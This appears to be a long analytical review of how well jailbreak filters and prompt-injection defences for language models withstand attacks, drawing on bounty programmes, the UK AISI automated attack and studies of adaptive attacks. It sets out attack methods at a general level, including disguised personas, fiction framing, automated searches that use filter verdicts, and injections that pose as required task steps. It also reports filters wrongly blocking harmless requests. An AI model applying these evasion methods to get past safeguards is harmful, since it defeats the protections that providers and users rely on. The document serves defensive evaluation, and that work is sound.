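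Young suspects that developers trained some filters on the published prompts, which would make those prompts a poor test. This is plausible, but many of the new prompts also differed in style, presenting a harmful request as business or academic research. Such requests may be harder to recognise whether or not a filter was trained on the published prompts. Testing filters on new prompts in the older styles would help to separate the two explanations.

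The score of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell by only 6.5 percentage points. But Young found that when this filter and one from Nvidia were asked to classify some prompts, they produced the harmful content instead.

### Comparisons of commercial filters

Many businesses use the filters that their cloud provider sells alongside its models. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compared three of these filters in early 2025, without naming the platforms. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells its own AI protection. The team set every filter to its strictest level, put the same model behind each one, and tested them with 123 published jailbreaks that had worked before and 1,000 harmless prompts.

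The first platform's input filter blocked 53% of the jailbreaks and one harmless prompt. The second platform's filter blocked 91% of the jailbreaks and six harmless prompts. The third's blocked 92% of the jailbreaks, two more than the second's, but also 131 harmless prompts.

*Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consulting firm Wavestone, reports higher detection rates than Unit 42 does. Wavestone left the filters at their default settings and attacked them with an automated testing tool. The filters from Amazon, Google and Microsoft each blocked between 95% and 97% of the attacks. Unit 42's figures may be lower because it chose jailbreaks that had already succeeded.

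Wavestone also tested a larger group of filters on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Two open tools, Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails, flagged every prompt, while another, LLM Guard, flagged none. Developers can configure these tools, so the results mostly show the danger of relying on the default settings. About a third of the prompts were malicious, so a useless filter that flags everything would get an F1 score of 50%, which can look merely mediocre.

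Known attacks vary greatly in how well they work. Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* tested published techniques by hand on 17 chatbot products in late 2024. Both the products' filters and their models' training affected the results. A once-famous prompt that assigns the model an unrestricted persona succeeded less than 10% of the time when the aim was harmful content. Requests set inside a story succeeded between 52% and 74% of the time, depending on the type of content. A test using mostly old persona prompts would have made the same products look much safer.

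### Attacks that the model would have refused anyway

In Unit 42's 2025 comparison, the output filters caught only two harmful answers on the first platform, one on the second and none on the third. One reason is that the model had already refused many of the requests, leaving nothing harmful to catch. A filter's detection rate therefore does not show how many successful attacks it prevents.

Zhang and colleagues tested six sets of attacks against Llama 3, a small open model from Meta. Without a filter, an average of 10.0% of the attacks succeeded. When Llama Guard checked the prompts, it flagged about 30% of the attacks, but the success rate fell only to 9.2%. Most of the attacks it flagged would have failed anyway, and it was worse at catching the effective ones. If it had caught both kinds equally well, the success rate would have fallen to about 7%.

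Llama Guard let through 95% of the prompts in MultiJail, a collection of harmful requests translated into several languages. Only 4.4% succeeded, the same share as with no filter, because the model itself refused most of them. On a model with weaker training, many more of the requests that the filter missed could succeed.

### Which harmless prompts get flagged

In the Unit 42 comparison, the third platform mistakenly blocked 131 harmless prompts, including 95 maths questions and 25 requests to review ordinary computer code. Code review requests also accounted for the first platform's only mistake and all six of the second's. Unit 42 suggests that the filters classified features of ordinary code as signs of an attack. If so, they may make more mistakes with security professionals, who have good reasons to paste in code that really is dangerous.

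The harmless prompts came from collections of photography prompts, encyclopaedia questions, maths problems and Python code. None of these was medical, so the comparison offers little guidance on how the filters would treat a nurse's question about a lethal dose. Young cites earlier research finding that filters perform consistently worse in languages other than English, and most filters in Zhang and colleagues' tests missed a large share of MultiJail. But every prompt in MultiJail is harmful, so those results don't measure how often a filter would wrongly flag, say, a Bengali speaker asking about medication.

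The way a developer asks a filter for a verdict can affect its mistakes as much as the subject of the prompt does. When Zhang and colleagues removed SelfGrader's question about how harmless a prompt is, the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flagged rose from 1.9% to 29%. The share of attacks that got past it fell only from 2.5% to 1.2%.

Llama Guard errs in the opposite direction. In Young's tests, the Llama Guard models passed 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 22% of harmful ones.

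### What filters cost in time and money

Filters also add delay. On Zhang and colleagues' hardware, the chatbot took 0.86 seconds per prompt. Llama Guard added 0.71 seconds, SelfGrader added 0.77, and GuardReasoner, which reasons in several steps before reaching a verdict, added about 12. The slowest filter added almost 40 seconds. The researchers were comparing their own method with its rivals, and faster machines would shorten these times, but a filter that takes many times longer than the chatbot would be hard to run on every message.

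Businesses can rent Google's filter for $0.10 per million tokens, Amazon's for $0.15 per million characters and Microsoft's for $0.38 per million characters, according to Wavestone. An English token averages about four characters, so Amazon's price is roughly $0.60 per million tokens and Microsoft's is roughly $1.50.

### How many flags are correct?

A false positive rate well below 1% can still leave most flags mistaken, as in the first section's example of 100,000 prompts. In an invented example of a larger service, a chatbot receives 100 million prompts a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is adversarial. That makes 10,000 adversarial prompts and 99,990,000 harmless ones. The filter catches 95% of the adversarial prompts, or 9,500.

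If the false positive rate is 0.05%, the filter also flags about 50,000 harmless prompts:

share of flags that are correct = 9,500 / (9,500 + 49,995) ≈ 16%.

At a false positive rate of 0.38%, the filter flags about 380,000 of 100 million harmless prompts, and only 2.4% of its flags are correct. At the 13.1% rate Unit 42 measured on the strictest platform, fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct.

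If the filter with the 0.05% false positive rate caught every adversarial prompt, the share of its flags that are correct would rise only from 16% to 17%. Halving the false positive rate would raise that share to about 28%.

Small tests cannot measure rates this low. The first platform in Unit 42's comparison flagged one of 1,000 harmless prompts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.56%. That range includes both 0.05% and 0.38%, so a provider could not tell from the test whether to expect 50,000 mistaken flags a day or 380,000.

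Real traffic provides far more prompts, but nobody has labelled them as harmless or adversarial. The flag rate therefore mixes correct flags with mistaken ones:

flag rate = (false positive rate × share of harmless prompts) + (detection rate × share of adversarial prompts).

Cunningham and colleagues report that their system would have refused 0.05% of production queries. That figure includes all refusals. Anthropic's announcement describes it as refusals of harmless queries, which would be right only if none of the refused queries were harmful. The false positive rate could be lower than 0.05%, but not meaningfully higher, because almost all traffic is harmless.

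How much lower depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the filter in the example flags exactly 0.05% of all traffic, or 50,000 prompts a day. If 1 in 10,000 prompts is adversarial, 9,500 of the flags are correct, or 19%. If 1 in 2,000 is adversarial, 47,500 are correct, or 95%. Because the flag rate is the same in both cases, a provider has to examine at least a sample of the flagged exchanges, using people or another model, to find out which is closer to the truth.

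### How many people try jailbreaks?

Grosse and Ebert's survey from June and July 2024 gives some idea of how many ordinary users try to get around refusals. Of the 834 weekly chatbot users who answered the relevant questions, 351 had been refused at least once. About two-thirds of those (231) had tried to get the answer anyway, and about half of the 231 had tried more than once.

Respondents could choose more than one reason, and 129 said they were testing the chatbot's limits, 121 that they were having fun and 120 that they wanted particular information. One person was writing a book, and the chatbot would not describe a gory scene. Another believed the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. The survey had no question about intent to harm, and few people would volunteer that, so we can't tell from it how many respondents intended harm.

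Because so many people persist after a refusal, mistaken refusals could make harmless users look like attackers. A nurse whose question about a lethal dose gets blocked may rephrase it three times, add that she works in a hospital, and then present it as fiction. The filter may flag each new version too, and her record would then contain several apparent jailbreak attempts.

Adversarial prompts can be very rare even if a quarter of users have tried a jailbreak. If everyone sends ten prompts a day and a quarter of users try one jailbreak a year, each of those users makes one attempt in 3,650 prompts. The rate across all users is then 1 in 14,600, close to the 1 in 10,000 in the invented example. On a general-purpose chatbot, many of the 9,500 flags that the example counts as correct could therefore come from people who were curious, bored or annoyed by an earlier refusal.

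## Do filters stop jailbreakers who adapt?

To test whether a filter withstands adaptive attacks, a developer needs attackers with time, a goal and some feedback. Some companies pay outsiders to attack their filters, a practice security researchers call red-teaming. Others write software that does it.

### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

Anthropic first offered outsiders up to $15,000 to beat a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single strategy. According to Anthropic's 2025 announcement, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless prompts to be practical, so the test mainly showed that a very strict filter is hard to beat.

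In February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. The filters held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got answers to all eight questions. One had a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on every question. Another came close, but had to supply parts of the last answer and change the method for some of the other questions. Anthropic judged that the remaining two had not found a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

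Anthropic puts the effort at about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats, but this counts only the 339 people who passed at least one question. About 98% of the nearly 14,000 people who tried the challenge never passed a question, despite averaging nearly 40 chats each. The filters were therefore very effective against casual attempts but much less effective against the few skilled jailbreakers.

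The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone who wanted to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though it could normally have investigated users who kept triggering them and retrained the filters on those users' messages. But real attackers have no deadline. All four successes came in the last two days, so a longer challenge would probably have produced more.

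### Four versions of the filter

Cunningham and colleagues used a similar method to compare four versions of the system, offering testers up to $25,000 in some rounds and $35,000 in others. Testers again tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each question, a language model made a checklist of details from the answers of a model without safeguards. A tester's answer passed if it included at least half as many of these details as an answer from a model without safeguards. An attack that passed on six or more questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

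| Version | Model it guarded | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
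| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The final system's rate is about a quarter of the oldest one's, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four. But that rate depends on a single discovery. The intervals in the table assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate per query, which is called a Poisson model. The limits for one observed event are the expected numbers λ that satisfy

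1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025 and e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025,

or about 0.025 and 5.6. Dividing these by 198 thousand queries gives 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand. The oldest system's estimated rate, 0.019, falls well inside that range.

Two intervals can overlap even when the systems really differ, so it is better to compare the systems directly. The oldest and final systems had 14 vulnerabilities between them, and the final one received 22% of their combined queries. If both were equally easy to break, testers would find one or none of the 14 in the final system about 15% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck.

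The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together, all of which judge the answer along with the prompt. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate filters. Chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the newer systems less than 5% of the time. The change to exchange classifiers therefore probably helped, as Cunningham and colleagues expected. It remains unclear which of the three is hardest to break.

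These calculations also assume that testers worked under the same conditions, which they did not. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers sample questions with their rubrics to practise on. It also paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The practice material should have made testers more effective, but the new payments gave them less reason to report partial successes. Only the two-stage and final systems were tested under the same rules. Testers found five vulnerabilities in the two-stage system and one in the final system. If the two were equally vulnerable, a result this good for the final system would occur about half the time.

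The models that the classifiers guarded also differed. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because in earlier tests, how well the whole system resisted jailbreaks depended largely on the strength of the classifiers.

They also report that nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of attempts. Testers had found four for the oldest system, which they estimated took an average of 27 hours each. At the same rate per query, testers would find about 1.1 universal jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, with a 32% chance of finding none. The final system's single vulnerability took 30 hours to find, longer than the fastest discovery for any other version. But the fastest of thirteen discoveries will usually be quicker than the only discovery in another test, even if both systems are equally hard to break.

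Bounty results can also miss weaknesses, because bounty hunters don't include every capable attacker. Testers in Anthropic's programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system either, but according to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues found that errors in the software around the classifier could also create effective jailbreaks, however well the classifier judged prompts. A developer therefore has to test the whole product, not just the filter.

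### The UK institute's automated attack

Software can keep trying long after a person would give up. In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, which describes software that revises its attack without human help. The software learns only whether the filter flagged each attempt, so it can attack a commercial chatbot from outside, without access to the filter's scores or inner workings.

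The attack took about 660,000 queries and $330 to get past the Constitutional Classifiers for biology, and about 800,000 queries and $210 to get past the input classifier that OpenAI used to guard GPT-5. The software developed the attack on a single question, but the attack also worked on others. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme. Both companies said it was the first attack of its kind they knew of to succeed against these filters.

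Davies and colleagues scored the answers with rubrics that listed specific technical details. Against Anthropic's filters, the average score rose from 0% to 25.5%. It rose to 68% with further prompting to draw out fuller answers, and the best answers within 50 queries per question averaged 80.4%. Against OpenAI's filter, the average was 75.6%, and the best of 50 attempts averaged 94.3%. The averages of 25.5%, 68% and 75.6% leave out attempts that returned nothing, so they overstate how productive a typical attempt was. The researchers used different questions for each company, so the scores do not show which filter was weaker.

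The query bill also leaves out most of the work behind the attack, which took months of research to develop. The researchers used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and they acknowledge that an ordinary account would probably have lost access after so many flags. The software attacked only the filters. To stop the models themselves from refusing, the researchers used simple jailbreaks that people had already found. They considered this the easier part, since human attackers regularly get past a model's training but struggle with separate classifiers. They did not test filters whose verdicts vary widely between runs, which would give the software less reliable feedback.

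Better filters took more queries to break. Davies and colleagues also attacked a simple filter, a small OpenAI model instructed to detect harmful text, and needed only 25,000 to 30,000 queries. The two commercial filters took more than 20 times as many. Human testers needed fewer than that, finding one universal jailbreak per 174,000 queries in Cunningham and colleagues' oldest system. But the automated queries cost about a twentieth of a cent each, so an attacker can afford for most of them to fail.

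Davies and colleagues probably beat an earlier version of the system in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, not the final one. They attacked the classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025. Anthropic began its trial of the final system on 1 December, and the system did not act on its results during that trial.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) reports a later test against a newer filter. The researchers used 25 harmful biology prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and scored each exchange with the latest Constitutional Classifier that Anthropic had deployed. The institute's attack evaded the classifier on 92% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the model. The paper describes the target as an exchange classifier, so it is unclear whether it was the final system from January or included that system's probe. With only 25 prompts,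 even a 100% evasion rate is compatible with the attack failing up to about 14% of the time.

A common argument is that jailbreaks are less dangerous than they look, because getting past a filter often means disguising the question or the answer, and this extra work can make the model less capable. In the same test, Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect with Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions with four possible answers each. The model normally got 74.2% right, but it got 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Guessing would have given 25%. A filter that leaves an attacker with only the second method has provided considerable protection, even though the attacker got through.

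In the May tests, the institute's attack reduced the models' capabilities by less than 5%. The closest competing attack evaded the filter on 84% of prompts for two of the three models, but reduced capabilities by 10% to 14%.

In its account of the attack, UK AISI argues that filters that judge one interaction at a time will struggle to stop it. It recommends monitoring for patterns across interactions, because the search triggers so many flags.

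### An attacker that learns

The institute's attack needed hundreds of thousands of queries, but another kind makes far fewer attempts and learns more from each. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to write jailbreak prompts for another. After every eight prompts, the software adjusted the attacking model's parameters to make its most successful prompts more likely. The attacking model had 120 attempts at each forbidden request, then started afresh with the next.

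In one experiment, Hu and colleagues attacked the small version of Llama 3 without a filter, then with each of three open filters in front of it: Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. A flagged prompt returned nothing and counted as a failure, so the attacker learned both to avoid the filter and to get the model to answer. The results below are attack success rates on 200 forbidden requests.

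| Filter | One attempt | 120 attempts without learning | 120 attempts with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 64.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.0% | 50.5% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 4.5% | 45.5% | 59.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 6.0% | 49.5% | 62.0% |

The learning attacker did almost as well against a filtered model as the non-learning attacker did against an unfiltered one. The filters still gave some protection. Qwen3Guard, for example, stopped the learning attacker on nearly a quarter of the requests where it would otherwise have succeeded.

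Most of the attacker's success came from repeated attempts. With Llama Guard 3, an attacker that succeeded on 6% of single attempts succeeded on half of the requests when it had 120 attempts. If the attempts had been independent and every request equally hard, it would have succeeded on more than 99%. There must therefore be some requests on which nearly every prompt from an attacker that does not learn will fail. Learning helps with these because the attacker can move away from the kinds of prompt that keep failing. Hu and colleagues estimated that, in the same set-up without a filter, an attacker that did not learn would need about 17 times as many attempts to match the one that did, though they do not expect that figure to hold for other models.

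These success rates are probably too high. A single classifier scored the attacks and also supplied much of the reward used to train the learning attacker, which may therefore have learned to get answers that the classifier counted as successes but that weren't useful. Hu and colleagues checked for this in their unfiltered tests. The learning attacker's success rate was 66% under a stricter rule that also excluded refusals. It was 45.5% when an independent judge scored the attacks, and 31% when the answer also had to be useful. The difference was much larger on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where the rate fell from 47.5% under the original scoring to 6% under the strictest. The learning attacker stayed ahead of the others each time, so these checks support the comparison between attackers more than the success rates.

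The researchers did not rescore the filtered tests in this way. They also did not test a commercial filter, so the result does not show how the same attacker would do against Constitutional Classifiers. It does matter for businesses that rely on open filters, because anyone can download such a filter and practise on a private copy, and the business has no record of those attempts.

Having a private copy of the filter is not enough for an attacker who cannot also practise on the model behind it. Hu and colleagues tried the prompts developed against Llama 3 on two other models, and 29% worked on one and 7.5% on the other. A business that combines an open filter with a model available only through a provider keeps some of this protection.

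### When developers test their own filters

Developers often report that their defences also resist adaptive attacks, but the strength of such a claim depends on how hard the attacker tried. GuardrailAgent compares prompts with known jailbreaks and then with summaries of attack strategies. Chang and colleagues tested it against two kinds of attacker.

The first attacker added stock instructions to the end of each jailbreak to confuse the model that runs the filter. The most effective addition lowered detection at the input stage from 93.1% to 85.9%. Chang and colleagues attribute the drop to the prompts looking less like known jailbreaks, since they saw no sign that the added text had reliably manipulated the filter.

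The second attacker replaced words with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until a prompt no longer resembled the stored jailbreaks. Of 1,440 prompts, 232 passed the first comparison, 48 passed both input checks, and 20 (1.4%) produced a successful jailbreak. The original prompts had succeeded more often, at a rate of 4.9%.

An adaptive attack should not do worse than the attack it started from, because the attacker can go back to the original. Someone who tried both versions of each prompt would succeed at least 4.9% of the time. The reworded prompts did worse because the attacker received feedback from only one of the two input checks. It stopped rewording a prompt once it passed that check, without testing whether the second check would catch it or the model would still answer it. The test shows that this attacker was weak, but not how well GuardrailAgent would do against one that learned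 from the whole system.

There are hints that GuardrailAgent would do worse against jailbreakers who adapt to it. It caught all the prompts built on two fixed templates, but only 70% to 91% of those from two attacks that repeatedly revise their prompts using the chatbot's replies. Chang and colleagues explain that the revised prompts vary more in meaning, so fewer of them resemble anything in the filter's memory. Those attacks were not even designed to get around GuardrailAgent. The researchers also chose old chatbots because their built-in safeguards were weak. That makes it easier to see what the filter contributes, but harder to predict how it would perform with a current model.

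Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences and found that weak tests had made many of them look far stronger than they were. A convincing test would give the attacker feedback from every part of the defence, a large budget and the freedom to change methods. By that standard, the bounties and the institute's attack are much better evidence about Anthropic's filters than the synonym test is about GuardrailAgent.

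### How expensive does an attack have to be?

"Robust" can mean that no attack works, or that attacks require more resources than most attackers can or will commit. None of the filters described here stops every attack, and their developers do not claim otherwise. Cunningham and colleagues write that no defence is perfectly robust. Anthropic said in 2025 that it still knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in use, although researchers had described similar attacks on neural networks more than ten years earlier. It argues for the classifiers on the grounds that the few jailbreaks that get through take far more effort to find.

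A universal jailbreak lets the attacker spread that effort over many questions. If it costs F to find and m to use each time, then an attacker with n questions pays

cost per question = F/n + m.

Testers reported an average of 27 hours for the oldest system, which works out to about three and a half hours per question if the jailbreak answers eight questions and about 16 minutes if it answers a hundred. If the finder shares the jailbreak, other people spend only m until the provider notices and blocks it. This is a good reason for Anthropic to pay its testers more for universal jailbreaks than for attacks that work on fewer questions.

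The largest expense in the institute's automated attack was the months of research. Once the software exists, a new attack costs a few hundred dollars in queries, so blocking the text the software found might only force an attacker to run the software again. Davies and colleagues argue that their attack exploits general properties of classifiers, so a developer cannot fix it like an ordinary bug. They withheld their code and some details to keep the research expensive for everyone else. Experienced engineers who tried to rebuild the attack from the published paper still faced substantial development work. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, released their code.

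Whether the time and money needed for a jailbreak deter an attacker depends on who the attacker is. Davies and colleagues point out that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled people, who have smaller budgets and would struggle to build such an attack. Few of the curious or bored users in Grosse and Ebert's survey would spend 27 hours on a jailbreak. A spammer might give up because a message that takes a day's work to produce is not worth sending.

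Someone planning to make a chemical or biological weapon could be willing to work for months, and 27 hours would be a small part of that. The filter may still stop them if they lack the skill to find a jailbreak and don't know anyone who would supply one. It may also leave them with a jailbreak that makes the answers less accurate. With no grader to tell them which answers were wrong, they might discover a mistake only after weeks in a laboratory. This uncertainty makes the answers harder to use, but it does less to keep an attacker from getting past the filter. An attacker can usually see whether a prompt was blocked, and the institute's software needed no other feedback to find a way through.

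## Do filters stop instructions hidden in outside text?

A filter against jailbreaks can look for content that nobody should get, such as instructions for making a toxin, but the text planted in a prompt injection often contains nothing of that kind. It may only be a request to forward an email, delete a file or add someone to a group chat. Assistants do these things for their users every day, and the request is an attack only because the user did not want it.

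### When an ordinary sentence is an attack

Suppose a calendar entry includes a note asking the reader to email the guest list to the caterer. If the user has told her assistant to finish the preparations for the event, sending the list is part of the job. If she has only asked when the event starts, an assistant that sends the list is following instructions from whoever wrote the note. A filter that reads only the calendar entry receives the same text in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. A filter that also reads her request, as DataFilter does, might distinguish them, but it probably can't verify that the address belongs to the caterer.

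OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. The email looked like a follow-up about a restructuring and listed several plausible office tasks, but it was written to make an AI assistant send an employee's name and address to an outside system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked the assistant to research that day's emails about a process for new employees. According to OpenAI, filters that sort incoming text into malicious and ordinary do not usually catch attacks this well developed, because they would have to detect a lie, often without the context needed to check it.

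Checking the model's answer also helps less than it does with jailbreaks, because the answer can contain nothing harmful even when the attack succeeds. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a test in which a planted email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary it gives the user.

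### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on twelve defences, ten tested against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

The researchers used four families of adaptive attack. The first uses gradients, which are calculations from inside a model that estimate how each small change to a text would affect the output. The second trains an attacking language model by rewarding its more successful attempts. The third is a search in which one language model rewrites earlier attempts, another grades the results from 1 to 10, and the software keeps the most promising ones for further rewriting. The fourth uses human attackers, more than 500 of whom took part in a contest with $20,000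 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they expected to work best, so no defence faced all four.

The attackers had a lot of information. When the search attacked a detector, it received the detector's verdict and confidence score, and it was allowed up to 800 queries per goal. The attacking model that learned from rewards read the methods section of each defence's paper. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, though nobody told them whether a defence was running. Someone who plants text in a stranger's inbox would normally see none of this, but could practise on a similar agent with the same filter.

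Defences that rely on wording or training did badly. One method marks which parts of the text to trust, and another repeats the user's request after the outside text. Fixed attacks had succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, but the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model that Meta trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the search.

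The detectors and MELON, a defence that relies on a hidden check, were tested against the search in AgentDojo. In this standard test, an agent handles simulated email, calendars, workplace chat and travel bookings. The results below are for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of queries is the median for successful attacks, and usefulness is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

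| Defence tested by Nasr and colleagues | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Queries needed | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other detectors, but an agent using it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected one, presumably because it flagged many harmless emails and calendar entries. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would keep its advantage if tuned to a tolerable false positive rate. The detectors did make attackers work harder, but 46 queries is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that the UK institute's software needed against commercial jailbreak filters.

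Many of the successful injections did not look harmful or contain an open attempt to override the user. They often presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted. A detector that flagged all such text would also flag many real office procedures.

The success rate also depended on the model behind the filter. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence, 75% with PromptGuard and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

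### Defences with a hidden check

DataSentinel and MELON both rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. For DataSentinel, this is the code that its decoy model has to repeat. To beat DataSentinel, an attacker has to divert the real model while letting the decoy repeat the code as usual. Nasr and colleagues tested this with two simple tasks, judging whether a text was positive or negative and judging whether it was spam. Their attacking model learned to make the target do one task when the user had asked for the other. The target did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The planted text worked by redefining the user's task instead of telling the model to abandon it.

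The attacking model performed poorly at first, so a short test would have made DataSentinel look strong. Midway through training, the model found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them.

MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise whatever the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, the outside text probably caused it, not the user's request. With Meta's Llama 3.3 as the model, the search got past MELON 76% of the time even when the attacker did not know how MELON worked, because some planted texts happened to trigger the action only in the first run. An attacker who knew the design could aim for this, and succeeded 95% of the time.

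*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) also reports that the detector DataSentinel failed every time under an adaptive attack. The attacker must be able to query the detector repeatedly or know how it works internally.

### Why the twelve results are not a ranking

Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures may not be comparable across defences, because they followed each original paper's test as far as they could. Even within AgentDojo, they left some attack goals out of Protect AI's score because it wrongly classified the secrets to be stolen as attacks and removed them. They also ran the search only once per scenario, although its results varied a lot from run to run.

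The contest results are even harder to compare. In the PromptGuard challenge, a larger share of attempts succeeded with the detector than without it against five of the six models. A detector that only blocks text is unlikely to make a model easier to attack. More likely, the people who tried the two versions differed in skill or effort.

At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. But that compares one run of the software with up to several hundred people. Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios, and the best of them succeeded on 75%. People and software were therefore closer than the first comparison suggests, though the results show that a defence can stop an automated attack and still fail against a person.

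### DataFilter under three kinds of attack

DataFilter, the sanitiser that Wang and colleagues trained to delete planted instructions, was not among the twelve. Its results depend heavily on the type of test.

DataFilter did very well against fixed attacks. On the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o, the strongest of four attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time without a defence. With DataFilter, none of the four succeeded more than 1.2% of the time. The most successful attack still worked about 36% of the time with PromptGuard and about 37% with DataSentinel.

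The researchers then wrote attacks aimed at DataFilter itself, such as instructions telling it to stay inactive. These succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, compared with 16% to 78% without the filter. They also reported how DataFilter did against the search used by Nasr and colleagues, one of whom supplied the results. The search succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 100% with no defence.

Wang and colleagues note that 83% was the lowest rate in their comparison, but they left out PIGuard. DataFilter's main advantage is that it let the agent keep working. In the GPT-4o tests, usefulness fell from 81.4% to 79.4% with DataFilter, but to 36.6% with DataSentinel. DataFilter also needed little extra computing, adding an estimated 3.7% to the cost and 4% to the time with the newer GPT-5.1.

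The results of the attacks that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand were almost no help in predicting the 83%. Those attacks tried to manipulate the filter, whereas many of the search's successful attacks, like those in Nasr and colleagues' tests, looked like a necessary part of the user's task. DataFilter is trained to keep text relevant to the task, so it has difficulty removing an injection that seems relevant.

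### Retests in 2026

In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested DataFilter and seven other defences on 13 sets of tasks, mostly answering questions about documents or summarising them. The attacks tried to do things like insert an advertisement or a phishing link, or falsely tell the user that a subscription had expired. These aims were more realistic than those in many earlier tests. A language model adapted each attack to the document it would appear in.

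Each attack took three forms. The first two used fixed text, one plainly stating what the attacker wanted and the other adding well-known tricks. For the third, a small language model rewrote the text in ten styles, then revised the versions that failed according to whether the defence had caught them or the target model had ignored them. The table shows average attack success rates, and usefulness without an attack.

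| Defence tested by Geng and colleagues | Fixed, plain | Fixed, with tricks | Adaptive | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 72% | 99% | 74% |
| PISanitizer | 11% | 4% | 86% | 74% |
| PromptArmor | 50% | 58% | 92% | 74% |
| DataFilter | 37% | 22% | 58% | 63% |
| PromptGuard | 30% | 25% | 92% | 66% |
| PIGuard | 27% | 22% | 79% | 72% |
| DataSentinel | 26% | 12% | 45% | 55% |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 0% | 1% | 15% |

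The added tricks made the attacks more effective when there was no defence, but less effective against most of the defences, because a filter can recognise a stock phrase. PISanitizer, which Geng helped to develop, stopped nearly all the fixed attacks but few of the adaptive ones. Attention Tracker stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also blocked most of the legitimate work.

DataFilter did much worse against fixed attacks here than in its developers' tests. The difference probably comes from the attacks, since only 1% of them succeeded when Geng and colleagues ran DataFilter on SEP, one of the test sets Wang and colleagues used. Injections written to suit the document seem much harder for it to detect.

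DataFilter's average attack success rate of 58% under adaptive attack also understates the risk on tasks with short texts, where the rate was between 65% and 98%. Several tasks with long documents lowered the average, but on those DataFilter also damaged the text. Its usefulness fell from 100% to 34% when the model had to find a particular passage, and from 61% to 21% when it had to complete computer code. DataFilter may have removed the attack on those tasks only because it removed so much else.

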